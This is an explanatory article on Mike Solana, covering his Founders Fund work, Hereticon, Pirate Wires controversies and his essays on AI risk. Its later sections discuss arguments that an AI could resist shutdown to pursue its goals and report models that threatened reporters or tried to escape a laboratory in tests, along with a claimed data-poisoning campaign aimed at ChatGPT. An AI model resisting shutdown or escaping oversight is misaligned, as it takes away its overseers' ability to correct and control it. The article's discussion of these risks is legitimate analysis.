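# Mike Solana: Founders Fund, Pirate Wires and his writing on AI

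## Career at Founders Fund and the Hereticon conference

Mike Solana is an American writer, the chief marketing officer of the venture capital firm Founders Fund, and the founder and editor-in-chief of Pirate Wires, a media company that covers technology, politics and culture. Peter Thiel, Ken Howery and Luke Nosek started Founders Fund in 2005. It managed about $17 billion by 2025 and has invested in SpaceX, Palantir, the weapons maker Anduril and the AI laboratory DeepMind.

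People who follow the AI debate read Solana, who is not an AI researcher, because he works among the investors who fund the industry and writes about the people who want to slow it down. Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, said on television in November 2024 that Pirate Wires gave good insight into how Donald Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley think. A year later, Newcomer's podcast interview *Silicon Valley’s Media War* (2025) introduced him as a leading voice of a "Tech Heretic" movement. He also has a stake in the argument, since his employer profits when technology companies grow.

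Several terms come up constantly in Solana's writing and in the replies to it. The "tech right" is a loose label for technology founders, investors and writers who oppose progressive politics and favour fast technological growth. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee the results. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. "AI doomer" is a mostly hostile term for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity, and "decel", short for "decelerationist", is an insult for people who want AI development slowed. Many of the people called doomers or decels belong to one of two overlapping groups. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning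 to do the most good, and part of it prioritises risks from AI. The Rationalists are the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning and AI risk.

### From Penguin to Founders Fund

Solana earned an English degree from Boston University in 2007 and went into publishing. He edited non-fiction at Penguin in New York, where he acquired and developed bestselling books on technology, politics, philosophy and humour, according to *Mike Solana*, a biography on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He published a novel, *Citizen Sim: Cradle of the Stars*, in 2014.

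Solana met Thiel through politics, as he recounted in Pirate Wires' *More American Than America* (2025). In 2009 he read an essay in which Thiel described the Seasteading Institute, which hoped to help people found hundreds or thousands of tiny nations on the ocean, outside the law of any existing state. Solana wrote to the institute's founder, Patri Friedman, and offered to write and work for it for free. Friedman accepted, and Solana met Thiel at one of the institute's meet-ups that year.

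He most likely joined Founders Fund in 2011. Zonebourse's *Michael Solana*, an entry in a French-language business database, gives his start date as 01/10/2011, which is 1 October in French date order. The entry also lists him as a private equity investor, which doesn't match the firm's description of his work, so it is only moderately reliable. Transgender Map's *Michael Solana*, a profile on an activist site hostile to him, also gives 2011 but lists him as chief marketing officer from the first day.

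That last detail is almost certainly wrong. He was a vice president when reporters quoted him in October 2019 and when Erik Torenberg interviewed him in 2020. Upstream later re-released that interview as *Mike Solana on Thinking Freely and What Tech Means for Culture*. Reason magazine gave him the same title in the spring of 2022. By February 2024 the investor Joe Lonsdale was introducing him as chief marketing officer, in *Mike Solana on Exposing Government*, so his title changed between those dates. One podcast notice describes him as an entrepreneur in residence, a title venture firms usually give to someone deciding what company to start next. He may have held it for a while, or the host may have made a mistake.

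Venture firms all offer money, and founders of the most promising start-ups can often choose their investors, so firms compete on reputation and connections. A marketing chief who makes podcasts and conferences can help with both. A podcast or a summit lets a firm show founders what it cares about before they need funding, and a good party lets them meet its partners. Mario Gabriele, who wrote a long history of Founders Fund, recalled on Not Boring's *Studying Peter Thiel and Founders Fund with Mario Gabriele* that Solana had told him, "The way to escape competition is through authenticity." Thiel's 2014 book, *Zero to One*, similarly advises founders to avoid competition by doing what nobody else does. Solana's contribution to the book was one of the topics of his interview on Pod of Jake.

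Founders Fund's current staff page, *Michael Solana*, lists three productions under his name: the podcast Anatomy of Next, the annual summit Symposium (also called F50), and Hereticon. Earlier he also ran Shop Talk, a series of professional networking events. Anatomy of Next shows most clearly how the marketing works. According to the listing for Founders Fund's *Anatomy of Next*, the second season is about settling Mars. It covers how to thicken the atmosphere, thaw the plains and make an ocean, and then what politics, schooling, money, music and architecture might look like there. Founders Fund was the first institutional investor in SpaceX, which Elon Musk started to get people to Mars, so a series that treats a Martian town as a practical project helps that investment even if nobody mentions it. The series also fits what Solana seems to believe. He had complained in Wired in 2014 that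 dystopian science fiction was teaching people to fear technology, and the podcast also treated AI hopefully.

### Hereticon

In October 2019, the firm announced Hereticon, a three-day conference planned for the following May in New Orleans that would welcome speakers banned from other conferences. Solana told Business Insider that dissent was essential to human progress and that starting important conversations was "really the only goal". In his blog post, he invoked Galileo and Jesus Christ and complained that a culture fascinated by past heretics was trying to destroy living ones.

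Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel’s VC Fund to Host Conference for Ideological ‘Heretics’* quoted the conference's full list of topics: geo-engineering, transhumanism (the use of technology to remake the human body and mind), the abolition of college, "the benefits of starvation", constitutional monarchy, "revisionist demography", immortality, drag culture and building nations, with a late-night talk on UFOs and possibly a séance. The list did not include AI. Gizmodo treated the conference as a joke about rich men who feel persecuted, and disclosed that Thiel had secretly paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted its former parent company. The Daily Beast's *Peter Thiel’s VC Firm to Host a Meetup* was no kinder. Solana was meanwhile recruiting speakers. One person he approached that October recalled in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective being invited to a new kind of counter-cultural festival.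 The pandemic then delayed the conference for more than two years.

The first Hereticon finally opened in January 2022 at the Faena hotel in Miami Beach. Guests were under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The writer Antonio García Martínez (2022) nevertheless published an account, *A conclave of heretics in the capital of capital*. The opening session was "How to Pay for Sex", by the sex worker and writer Aella. After lunch the psychologist Diana Fleischman spoke on eugenics. She argued that people already practise it under other names, citing Jewish matchmaking that screens couples for inherited disease, the near-disappearance of Down's syndrome births in Denmark through selective abortion, and how selective women are when they buy sperm. García Martínez thought the conference was meant for exactly this kind of subject, a common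 practice that nobody may call by its name. In a theatre full of people without masks, the economist Tyler Cowen told him he guessed that 10 to 15 percent of them had COVID. García Martínez caught it, and his impression was that nearly everyone else did too.

That detail is awkward because Solana had made the pandemic a main example in his argument, which he set out in an interview with Peter Suderman that Reason published in May 2022 as *Mike Solana Wants You To Commit Thoughtcrimes*. Solana uses "thoughtcrime", George Orwell's word from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, for opinions that people are not supposed to share. He also uses it for what Charles Fort, an early twentieth-century collector of unexplained events, called "damned data", meaning compelling evidence that no one will look at. Solana said that most people, himself included, are wrong about a lot of things, but that every new and interesting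 thing in history began as a thoughtcrime, so a culture with no room for them has stopped growing. His examples were the Wuhan doctor who tried to warn of the virus and the technology workers who stopped shaking hands early in 2020 while reporters made fun of them. In a video notice for Freethink's *Hereticon explained by founder Mike Solana*, he went further and said that the future he wants to build is impossible if people may not even speak important ideas.

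The history Solana appeals to is real, but even if most good new ideas once sounded heretical, it does not follow that a given heresy has much chance of being good, and he concedes this. His remaining argument is that missing one right idea does more harm than listening to a hundred wrong ones. That seems plausible for UFOs and seasteading. It is weaker where acting on a wrong idea can hurt other people, and he has granted that some new ideas are dangerous.

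Solana also told Suderman that critics of the 2019 announcement had framed the event as "a sort of Nazi conference". He said he had expected this, although the programme contained nothing about pure politics: "There's nothing about race, right?" He thought his critics saw everything in those terms and really objected to people who ignored the mainstream story. Most of the evidence from the first edition supports him. Sex work, drag, parapsychology and sorcery are not usual far-right topics, and Fleischman's talk, as García Martínez reports it, was about parents' choices, not ranking races. Still, readers were not overreacting when they worried about "revisionist demography" on a programme that Thiel's firm was paying for.

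That answer would not have worked for the second edition, where speakers discussed race and voiced views that most people would place on the hard right. *I Attended Hereticon* (Minding the Campus, 2024), a friendly account by an anthropologist who spoke there, describes a talk on the heritability of IQ in which differences between races and countries came up, and another whose speaker said that only deportations and border controls could prevent an Islamic takeover of Europe. But "far-right gathering" still misses much of what went on. At the same conference, a trans woman who works in gene editing debated an evolutionary biologist on whether biological sex is real, and the audience sided with the biologist. The anthropologist also heard some speakers complain that Hereticon had made heresy so comfortable that its ideas no longer counted as heretical.

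### The Apocalypse Ball and AI

The second edition ran from 28 to 31 October 2024, again at the Faena. Its theme was the end of the world, and this time AI was one of the main subjects. In a signed invitation posted on the Founders Fund site, Solana disagreed with both "celebrity safetyists" and "techno-optimists". He described the first group as believing that technology will certainly destroy mankind unless research stops in every field from synthetic biology to advanced computing, and the second as believing that only good has ever come of technology. He wrote that the danger was real, citing a pandemic that probably began in a laboratory, political turmoil in a world of nuclear weapons, and the unknowable implications of general AI as "mankind's first synthetic mind comes closer by the day to waking up". He concluded that "we are at risk of the apocalypse, and that is good", because such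 danger comes with living in an age of wonders.

He supported this by arguing that each fear implies a power. People who can wreck the climate can also control the weather, he argued, and if someone can design a plague, someone can design immunity. He answered the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI with orders to make paperclips converts the whole world into them, with cities woven in seconds out of Martian sand. This is more candid about risk than most writing from the tech right, but it doesn't address timing. Even if one technology could bring both the plague and the cure, the plague might arrive first, and a civilisation may not get a second attempt. He also somewhat caricatures safetyists, since many people who fear advanced AI are enthusiastic about technology in general and want limits on one branch of it.

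Solana did invite the other side, with a special welcome for "the most dedicated doomers". At an evening event called Fight Club, speakers debated whether governments should regulate AI to slow its progress. The anthropologist heard the same division in conversations around the hotel, where some guests worried about an AI takeover and others expected AI to solve the hardest problems of the day.

Solana played host in a tuxedo and a Deadpool mask. In *Hereticon II Apocalypse Ball Day Two Recap* (Solana, 2024), he told Pirate Wires subscribers that his staff had teamed up with students from the Stanford Review, the campus paper Thiel helped start, to write daily reports from the floor. His publication was openly covering an event he ran for his employer, which shows how little separates the two jobs. No third Hereticon appears to have followed, though the firm still lists the conference among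 his programmes.

### His politics, and what he said about existential risk

Solana said in the Reason interview that libertarianism had been his philosophy since high school. In college he drifted briefly into what he called "scary leftism", and later he briefly embraced anarcho-capitalism, the view that private contracts and firms could replace the state. By 2022 he still said that freedom was what he cared about, but he had come to disagree with other libertarians on several issues.

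Foreign policy was one of them. He did not want the United States to police the world, but he expected Russia and China to fill the space if it stopped, and doubted that this would be better. He also worried about China's influence on technology companies. Another was the power of the big platforms. He agreed with Suderman that Twitter had broken no constitutional rule when it banned Donald Trump in January 2021, but said that this was his trouble with libertarians: "They always go back to the rules." It bothered him that perhaps ten executives could together remove a sitting president from the internet. Suderman suggested that people could build alternatives. Solana replied that free-speech platforms fill up with people banned everywhere else, turn into "right-wing toxic dumps" and never grow. He predicted that Trump would lose the next election if the companies behaved the same way again.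 The main platforms had let Trump back by early 2023, so his victory in 2024 does not test the forecast.

Solana's political opinions do not closely match any one party's. RealClearBooks' *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024), an extract from a profile in The Atlantic, quotes him calling Trump "the greatest clown in human history", not entirely as an insult, and the court cases against Trump "fake show trials". He liked J. D. Vance and thought that fewer people should vote. He once said that the Capitol rioters of January 2021 should have been shot, but later took that back.

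For readers interested in AI, Solana's most important remark to Suderman in 2022 was "At moments of real existential risk, I'm willing to sacrifice liberty." He was talking about war, but the remark is easy to misuse as support for strict controls on AI laboratories, because "existential risk" in discussions of AI usually means human extinction or something near it. Russia had just invaded Ukraine, Putin was threatening to use nuclear weapons, and American technology companies were taking sides on their own. Musk was sending Starlink terminals to Ukraine, and Microsoft was fighting malware that appeared to come from the Russian government. Solana feared that a company acting alone might drag the country into a wider conflict, because Moscow would treat anything an American firm did as an act of the American state. In ordinary times, he said, the government should have no relationship with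 private companies when they act abroad. With a nuclear power making threats, he wanted them to coordinate with Washington and follow one national strategy. He knew the usual objection that governments rarely return the powers they take in an emergency, and pointed to COVID as a small example, but he thought disunity in the face of a nuclear threat was worse.

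## Pirate Wires, from newsletter to media company

Pirate Wires grew out of Problematic, a podcast Solana started in March 2020. The name Pirate Wires reminded him of pirate radio and internet piracy. He began writing the newsletter that summer, while living in San Francisco, stuck at home and angry. When Pirate Wires later opened its own website, he recalled watching the city "crumble" while prominent writers treated this as normal and even necessary. He disagreed, and soon found a large audience that did too. One of his first subjects was the people at social media companies who decided what counted as misinformation.

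Solana first published on Substack, a service that lets writers sell email newsletters and keep their own subscriber lists. Around January 2023 he raised a round of financing to expand, according to his Independence Day essay *We Are the Media Now* (2024). He hired writers and editors, added newsletters, and sometime between May 2022 and July 2024 moved the whole operation off Substack. He remained an investor in Substack and said so in the announcement, which praised the company's defence of free expression.

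The new site had four newsletters. Solana told new readers that The Industry covered the business and drama of technology, The White Pill covered hopeful science and engineering, and Dolores Park covered San Francisco politics. The flagship carried features, guest posts and his own letter every two weeks. The site also had a daily email and a weekly talk show. By October 2024 the Pirate Wires podcast had reached its seventy-second episode, in which Solana and his colleagues Brandon Gorrell, Riley Nork and Matt Marlinski discussed the vice-presidential debate and a threatened port strike. Other editors have included Blake Dodge, Harris Sockel, G. B. Rango and Ashley Rindsberg.

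Pirate Wires is usually said to have more than 100,000 subscribers, a figure that most likely includes free readers on its mailing lists. It is sometimes given as the number of paying subscribers, which is hard to believe. A subscription costs $20 a month or $120 a year, so 100,000 paying readers would bring in at least $12 million a year. Yet in July 2024 Solana described the company as "technically succeeding" and asked wealthy readers to buy 20 gift subscriptions each.

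### The case for charging readers

Most of Pirate Wires is behind a paywall, and Solana's argument for this starts with the collapse of the free news sites of the 2010s. Newspapers had once controlled their own distribution, which let them sell advertising. BuzzFeed and Vice instead relied on Facebook to send them readers for free, then sold those readers' attention to advertisers. When Facebook started charging for that reach, they had no alternative. The New York Times, meanwhile, had put up a paywall in 2011 and was running a wide range of newsletters by 2014. Solana concluded that a news company needs distribution, paid subscriptions and advertising, and that an email list is the only online distribution a publisher really owns.

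This part of the argument looks right. Vice, which investors had valued at $5.7 billion in 2017, filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

He also thinks that subscriptions make for better writing. A site that relies on cheap advertising has to attract attention on social media, where algorithms favour divisive material, and he argues that all such writing ends up sounding the same. He blames this writing for driving the country "to the brink of collapse". A publication whose readers pay in advance can ignore the algorithms and print what its editor finds interesting, which in his case has included pieces on eradicating pythons through gene editing and terraforming the Salton Sea.

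That is less convincing, because subscribers can reward outrage too. They choose a publication partly for its opinions and can cancel if those opinions change. Solana comes close to admitting this. In the same essay, he mocked the businessman Vivek Ramaswamy for advising BuzzFeed to welcome every political view, writing that "nobody subscribes, for money, to nothing", and he called content a business driven by hits. His own company also still relies partly on social media. He told rich supporters that linking to Pirate Wires there was a powerful way to help it, and its worst known mistake began as a post on X.

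### Money, ownership and AI investments

Founders Fund and Thiel reportedly helped fund Pirate Wires. Solana does not name any investors in his essay about the financing, and neither he nor the firm appears to have published the size of any stake. CoinDesk's *Mudslinging Sullies Prediction Markets Just as Sector's Prospects Brighten* (2024) describes him as the owner. He says his work at Founders Fund is separate, though the two jobs overlapped when Pirate Wires covered Hereticon.

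Christopher Beam, who profiled Solana for The Atlantic in October 2024, raised the possibility that Silicon Valley's money influences Pirate Wires too much. Solana maintained that the company was fully independent. He may well be right that no investor tells him what to print, but an editor who shares his investors' opinions and needs their friends as sources is likely to print what suits them anyway.

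Solana is fairly open about that second dependence in his July 2024 essay. He asked technology executives why they gave scoops to journalists who hated them, and told them to bring their information to a "value-aligned company" instead. They should "support the team that doesn't want you liquidated", he wrote, or stop complaining about the press. Making this offer in print is more honest than flattering sources in private, as plenty of reporters do, but it also gives his sources a reason to expect gentle treatment.

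In his defence, Solana says that he criticises technology companies all the time, and that this probably defines his work better than anything else. He can point to harsh coverage of Google, Apple and Twitter's old management. A damaging investigation of a company in which Founders Fund still has a large stake would be a harder test, and his essay does not cite one.

The conflict is largest in AI. Besides DeepMind, Founders Fund has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent. In 2019 it also led a $100 million investment in Scale AI, which prepares the data that laboratories use to train their models. Holding shares in several competing laboratories gives the firm a reason to dislike rules that would slow them all down, though no obvious reason to favour one of them. Solana, its marketing chief, edits Pirate Wires, which regularly writes about such rules.

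The Scale investment shows how readers can miss the conflict. Solana opened his July 2024 essay by defending Alexandr Wang, who then ran the company, against two TechCrunch articles about Wang's refusal to consider sex or race when hiring. He called the articles "hit jobs" but never mentioned in the essay that his employer had invested in Scale. He very likely would have defended Wang anyway, since he had been making the same argument about hiring for years, but readers should have been able to judge that for themselves.

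### The Trump token

On 17 June 2024 the Pirate Wires account on X announced that Donald Trump was launching an official cryptocurrency token, and that his son Barron was "spearheading" it. The token, DJT, ran on the Solana blockchain, which has no connection with Mike Solana. He reposted the announcement with the word "Scoop", which seemed to make it more credible, according to Fortune (2024).

Someone had created DJT in late March, but few people had traded it. Its price rose about sevenfold within half a day of the post, according to Blockworks' *Empire Newsletter*. Traders on the betting site Polymarket at one point gave even odds that the token was official. X users attached a note calling the post fake news, but the note later disappeared. Some people wondered whether hackers had taken over the account.

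Within days, an anonymous investigator known as ZachXBT undercut the story by showing that the token's creator was Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive convicted of securities fraud. ZachXBT collected a $150,000 bounty for the finding, according to The Block's *ZachXBT wins $150,000 bounty for exposing Martin Shkreli as DJT token creator*. Shkreli said that he had worked with Barron Trump and offered logs of video calls with someone identified as "bt" as proof, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-'pharma bro' Martin Shkreli claims he launched a crypto coin* (2024). The newspaper's columnist got no reply from the Trump campaign or the Trump Organization. A source close to the campaign told DL News that the campaign had nothing to do with the token.

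Barron Trump may have had some contact with Shkreli, but Roberts (2024), in *'Pharma Bro' behind DJT crypto token, no proof Barron Trump involved*, found no proof of it, and a conversation with the candidate's son would not have made the token official. Donald Trump launched a different memecoin in January 2025. Pirate Wires had told its readers something false about a token they could buy within seconds, and anyone who bought near the peak because of that claim probably lost money.

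### The Kalshi story

Five months later Pirate Wires published a much better piece of reporting, also about a market its readers could put money into. Kalshi and Polymarket are rival prediction markets. Kalshi was licensed in the United States, while Polymarket had agreed in a 2022 settlement to keep American traders out. On 13 November 2024 the FBI raided the home of Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan. On 22 November Solana and Gorrell reported in *Kalshi Paid Influencers to Target Polymarket CEO After FBI Raid* that Kalshi had paid social media personalities to spread the idea that Coplan was a criminal.

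Their best evidence was a screenshot of a group chat. In it, a member of Kalshi's growth team asked Antonio Brown, a former American football player with 2.2 million followers, to repost an item about the raid with a comment that Coplan seemed guilty. Kalshi's chief of staff also encouraged Brown, who posted the suggested words. Other screenshots appeared to show influencers discussing paid deals with Kalshi. A journalist at the right-wing site Gateway Pundit said a third party had offered him $3,500 for a "hit piece", but Pirate Wires said it could not verify this.

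Solana began by listing his conflicts of interest, which he called almost laughable. Founders Fund had invested in Polymarket, which paid Pirate Wires for advertisements in the daily email and mentions on the podcast. The Kalshi employee in the screenshot had recently interviewed for a job at Pirate Wires, and the publication had once worked on an article with Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour. Solana said these ties had at first made him not want to publish.

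The reporting held up. Mansour declined to comment when CoinDesk asked, but TechCrunch reported in December that he had admitted enlisting influencers against Polymarket in a podcast segment that is no longer available. The disclosures were fuller than most publications would have offered, but they don't show whether Pirate Wires would have worked as hard on a story that hurt Polymarket. Solana wrote that both Kalshi and Polymarket were using influencers to grow and that he was one of those influencers, yet the article is almost entirely about Kalshi's payments.

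### The Reddit network

The third case, which is harder to settle, is an article by Rindsberg that Solana published as editor-in-chief. *The Terrorist Propaganda to Reddit Pipeline*, published on 20 February 2025, claimed that a coordinated network had taken over some of Reddit's largest forums and was using them to spread propaganda from groups that the United States lists as terrorists, including Hamas and Hezbollah. Rindsberg had made a similar accusation about 40 Wikipedia editors in October 2024, and Elon Musk shared it with his followers.

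Rindsberg said the network was centred on r/Palestine, a forum with 270,000 members, and a chat server of the same name. He wrote that about 30 moderators connected with the network controlled at least 110 forums, some with no obvious connection to the Middle East. He counted eight of them among the 14 human moderators of r/Documentaries, which had 20 million members. Moderators can delete posts, ban users and pin posts to the top of the page, so such control would give a small group a lot of power. He also published images from the chat server in which members appeared to organise votes to push posts up or down.

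The strongest parts of the article are the overlapping moderators, which outsiders can check, and the organised voting, which the screenshots support. The claim of terrorist propaganda is much weaker. Several of his examples are posts quoting a translation service that republishes statements from armed groups, or advertising a rally by a banned organisation. Those might break Reddit's rules or even American law, but a handful of posts cannot show what 110 forums mostly contain. He also took the steady supply of films critical of Israel on r/Documentaries as a sign of manipulation, though many people would have posted such films unprompted during a war that filled the news every day. He relied on unnamed sources for his claim that Reddit's safety executives had laughed at warnings.

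He extended the accusation to AI. Pirate Wires told readers that the network was "data poisoning" ChatGPT by planting material that AI models would later learn from. The mechanism is plausible. OpenAI built part of the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 model, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, and both Google and OpenAI later signed deals for Reddit's content. But Rindsberg dates the network to the months after October 2023, too late to have affected GPT-3. His discussion of AI models and search engines gives an example of a Google search that ranked an r/Palestine post highly, but no example of a chatbot giving a distorted answer.

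### Politics and the press

San Francisco was Solana's first political subject and remains his favourite target, though he now lives in Miami. In an essay called "Extract or Die", he argued that the government was mismanaging the city and that technology entrepreneurs would run it better. Dolores Park made this criticism a regular subject. A 2024 Business Insider article, excerpted by Longreads, quotes headlines including "How San Francisco's DEI Industrial Complex Works" and "How San Francisco Attracts and Traps Homeless Transplants". Joe Lonsdale, a friendly interviewer, credited Pirate Wires with revealing how the city's taxpayers were funding protests that had closed the Bay Bridge. Lonsdale presented this as a revival of investigative reporting, which depends less on Solana's opinions than the rest of the publication's work does.

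Solana set out his view of the technology press most fully in *Mission Accomplished*, an essay from April 2024. Google had just fired dozens of employees after a sit-in over the war in Gaza, and its chief executive had told the rest that the office was no place to debate politics. Solana celebrated this as the end of a period in which a small group of activists had bullied a silent majority of technology workers. He traced the change to Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase, who in 2020 told staff that the company would stay out of politics and paid objectors to leave. Solana interviewed David Heinemeier Hansson, a founder of the software company Basecamp, who had done much the same in 2021 and described two weeks "in hell" afterwards, with about 2,000 emails and 30,000 tweets.

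The essay describes well what it felt like to be one of these executives, but it is weaker on the silent majority. Solana reports a poll by The Information in which a narrow majority of technology workers thought Armstrong had gone too far, then sets it aside because people in 2020 were afraid to say what they believed. Some surely were, but if fear explains every answer he dislikes, no poll could count against him, and he doesn't say what would. He also wrote that a mob of Trump supporters had rioted on Inauguration Day, but the attack on the Capitol took place two weeks earlier, on 6 January 2021.

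By September 2025 Solana was writing for The Atlantic, which had profiled him. His essay "The Abundance Delusion" was about a movement, associated with a book by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, that wants Democrats to make it easier to build things such as homes and power lines. Solana likes building too, and the profile put "Building stuff is good" first in its list of his opinions, as RealClearBooks quoted it. But he thought the movement's Democrats would struggle to win over what he called the "Luigi Left", after Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering a health insurance executive. Two days after the essay appeared, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and a Wall Street Journal column cited Solana on the difficulty moderate Democrats would have persuading the extremists in their coalition.

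Other publications disagree about Pirate Wires' politics. The Guardian has called it a conservative newsletter, Politico Magazine called it libertarian-leaning, and UnHerd called it "MAGA-adjacent". The journalist Radley Balko, whom Pirate Wires had criticised, described it in 2025 as a platform backed by rich people and popular with the "heterodox right". Each label fits some of what it publishes. Trae Stephens, a partner at Founders Fund, called it "techno-optimistic" and said that reading it was like being inside Solana's brain. Solana wrote in 2024 that he didn't consider that label an insult but that it was wrong, because he values technology and business as ideas and often criticises what companies do with them.

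## His essays on whether AI is dangerous

Solana defended technology years before he had a newsletter, in an August 2014 essay for Wired titled "Stop Writing Dystopian Sci-Fi—It's Making Us All Fear Technology". He argued that people look to fiction for ideas about what to build, so a culture that imagines only ruined futures is wasting its best chance to imagine good ones. He thought a few dire warnings might be healthy, but that science fiction had gone far past that.

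The novelist David Brin largely agreed. In *Science Fiction and our Dreams of the Future*, Brin (2014) blamed lazy plotting, since characters are easier to put in danger if civilisation is useless and everyone else is a fool. He also passed on the artist John Powers's objection to Solana's closing call for a hero to defeat our fears. Powers replied that the problems of the day require a society to act together. *The Stories We Tell About Technology*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, was harsher. Its writer was "flabbergasted" that anyone could think fear of machines drove the culture.

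Solana's claim about cause and effect is hard to test, and recent history counts against it. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and over the next thirty years the people who watched it and its sequels eagerly bought computers and smartphones. In Works in Progress' *Mike Solana on tech and its critics* (2020), Solana gave a milder explanation for the gloom. He said that most Hollywood writers don't hate the technology industry, but they need to put people in danger to keep a plot moving, and a perfect world offers very little danger. His own young adult novel, *Citizen Sim*, published four months after the Wired essay, fits this explanation. In it, a teenager runs from demonic creatures and interstellar assassins.

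Solana tried to offer the alternative in Anatomy of Next, a podcast he made for Founders Fund. He described its first season to Works in Progress as five episodes of "mythbusting", each taking a frightening science fiction story and offering a truer and more hopeful one. The subjects included AI, nuclear power and biotechnology. Software Engineering Daily's *Technology Utopia with Michael Solana* (2018) lists Nick Bostrom among the podcast's guests. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which led many educated people to worry about AI. Solana also released a separate conversation with him in July 2018, according to the episode list on Chartable. So Solana had very probably heard the serious case for worry from its best-known proponent when he wrote his sharpest essay against it in 2018.

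### "Rorschach"

In *Rorschach*, Solana (2018) wrote, "I don't fear artificial intelligence, I fear people who fear artificial intelligence." He republished the essay in Pirate Wires one Christmas. The year was most likely 2021, because in his new introduction he compares the old quarrel about AI with a then-current one about blockchain and never mentions ChatGPT. The title refers to the inkblot test, in which a psychologist learns about a patient from how the patient describes a meaningless blot.

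Solana begins by setting aside self-driving cars and advertising algorithms. He defines general AI as "a computer that wants stuff, and chiefly to live". It is conscious and just clever enough to make itself cleverer. In his account, each improvement makes the next one easier, so a machine created on a Tuesday might be twice as intelligent as any human by Wednesday afternoon and omnipotent by Friday.

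He then argues that we can't know what such a machine would want. He compares us to a dog that sees its owner summon light and ride around in a metal box, and has almost no idea why. Solana calls the gap between a dog's intelligence and a person's *x*, and puts the gap between the cleverest person and the machine at a conservative 1,000*x*. Nobody can picture a mind like that, and people who try imagine a larger version of their own, the only mind they know from the inside. He concludes that if they see a monster, they are afraid of something exactly like themselves, and he asks, "What would you do with unlimited power?"

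He exempts people who are frightened because everyone around them is, or because the media sell advertisements with horror stories. He aims the accusation at people who have thought hard enough about AI to write a screenplay or a book about it, or to start a company.

Solana is partly right, because people do imagine machines in their own image, and film-makers keep giving AI a human body for no technical reason. But researchers who worry about AI had been making the same point for years. In a 2008 paper on AI and global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned at length against assuming that a machine would have human emotions or motives, though he still thought it could kill everyone.

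He and Bostrom both argue that an AI could be dangerous without being malicious. Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom gave a more careful one in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom's paper makes two main claims. The first is that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very intelligent system could in principle have almost any final goal, including a stupid one. The second is that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips will both do better if they keep running, if nobody changes their goals, and if they have more computers, energy and raw material. People are an obstacle to some of this because they use resources and may try to switch the system off.

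A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking explained the part about shutdown using the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. If someone presses its off button, there will be no coffee, so a robot that compares the two outcomes will favour whatever keeps the button from being pressed, even if it doesn't fear death or care about itself.

Solana knew of this possibility. In "Rorschach" he lists it among the reasons a machine might destroy us ("Maybe we're just in its way"), but then says his subject is how people talk about AI. He says that in Anatomy of Next he had questioned the logic of the dystopian arguments. That division is reasonable, but it means the essay can't support its own opening line, because if the argument about goals and resources is sound, someone can fear AI without having violent thoughts.

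Solana's definition weakens his own argument. A machine that chiefly wants to live, and will soon be omnipotent, has an obvious motive to act against anyone who might turn it off. Nobody has to project that motive onto the machine, because it follows from his definition. Bostrom's argument assumes less, since it derives self-preservation from other goals.

The gap between the dog and its owner isn't much comfort either. A beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can predict that the grandmaster will win. And if nobody can know what the machine would want, nobody can know that it would be harmless, so one could just as easily say that optimists about AI are imagining a larger version of their own good nature. Either explanation might be true of a particular person, but knowing why someone believes something doesn't settle whether it's true.

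Later AI systems also complicate Solana's argument in a way he could not have foreseen in 2018. He pictured an alien mind, but these systems learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, so expecting them to have human habits is less foolish than he assumed. Some of those habits are unpleasant. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Clearer Thinking about models that threatened reporters and models that tried to escape the laboratory under certain test conditions. Their programmers wanted neither behavior and could not trace it to a line of code. These cases don't prove that a much stronger system would be deadly, but they give people a reason to worry that is based on observed behavior.

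### "Demonic" and the artists

By 2022 generative AI was in use, and Solana had become less sure of his views. His essay "Demonic", published in Pirate Wires around September 2022, began with an artist who had used an image model to search for the opposite of a phrase and kept finding the same haunted-looking woman. Solana took the excitement and fear around the pictures as a sign that something fundamentally new had arrived, perhaps the biggest change since the internet, though he didn't believe that anyone had opened a gateway to Hell.

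Most of the essay is enthusiastic. Solana imagined that a writer who can't draw could make comics, and that viewers could order a twenty-seventh season of their favourite show. He also imagined training a model on everything he had written, feeding it outlines and polishing the drafts. This would cut the time he spent on an essay from ten or twelve hours to one. He could run a media company from his bedroom with a couple of dozen clones, and descendants might ask a simulation of him for advice about their love lives.

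Solana's worries were about money and culture. Artists were asking whether companies had trained models on their work, and if so, why nobody had paid them. Engineers often answered that human artists copy each other too. Solana said he understood this, but asked how there could be any art if nobody had ever made anything original. He left the philosophical question open and thought the argument about pay was stronger. He argued that if a machine produces adequate illustrations for a thousandth of the price, talented people will stop becoming illustrators. The machine will then keep recombining work from the decades when people were still paid to invent things, and he thought the culture would be stuck, like the simulated 1999 in *The Matrix*.

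The point about pay is sound, but his conclusion about culture goes further than that point supports. Many new styles in music and painting came from people who earned almost nothing from them, and, as he had just said, cheap tools also let in people who could never have afforded a studio. Still, the worry that a technology might freeze the future is striking from the author of the Wired essay. He wanted parades for the engineers but also wanted them to proceed with "some caution".

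### "Chaos"

*Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)*, Solana's longer statement, appeared in issue 87 of Pirate Wires. It mentions that Joshua Browder had announced a plan for robot lawyers "at the top of the week", which dates the essay to about the second week of January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

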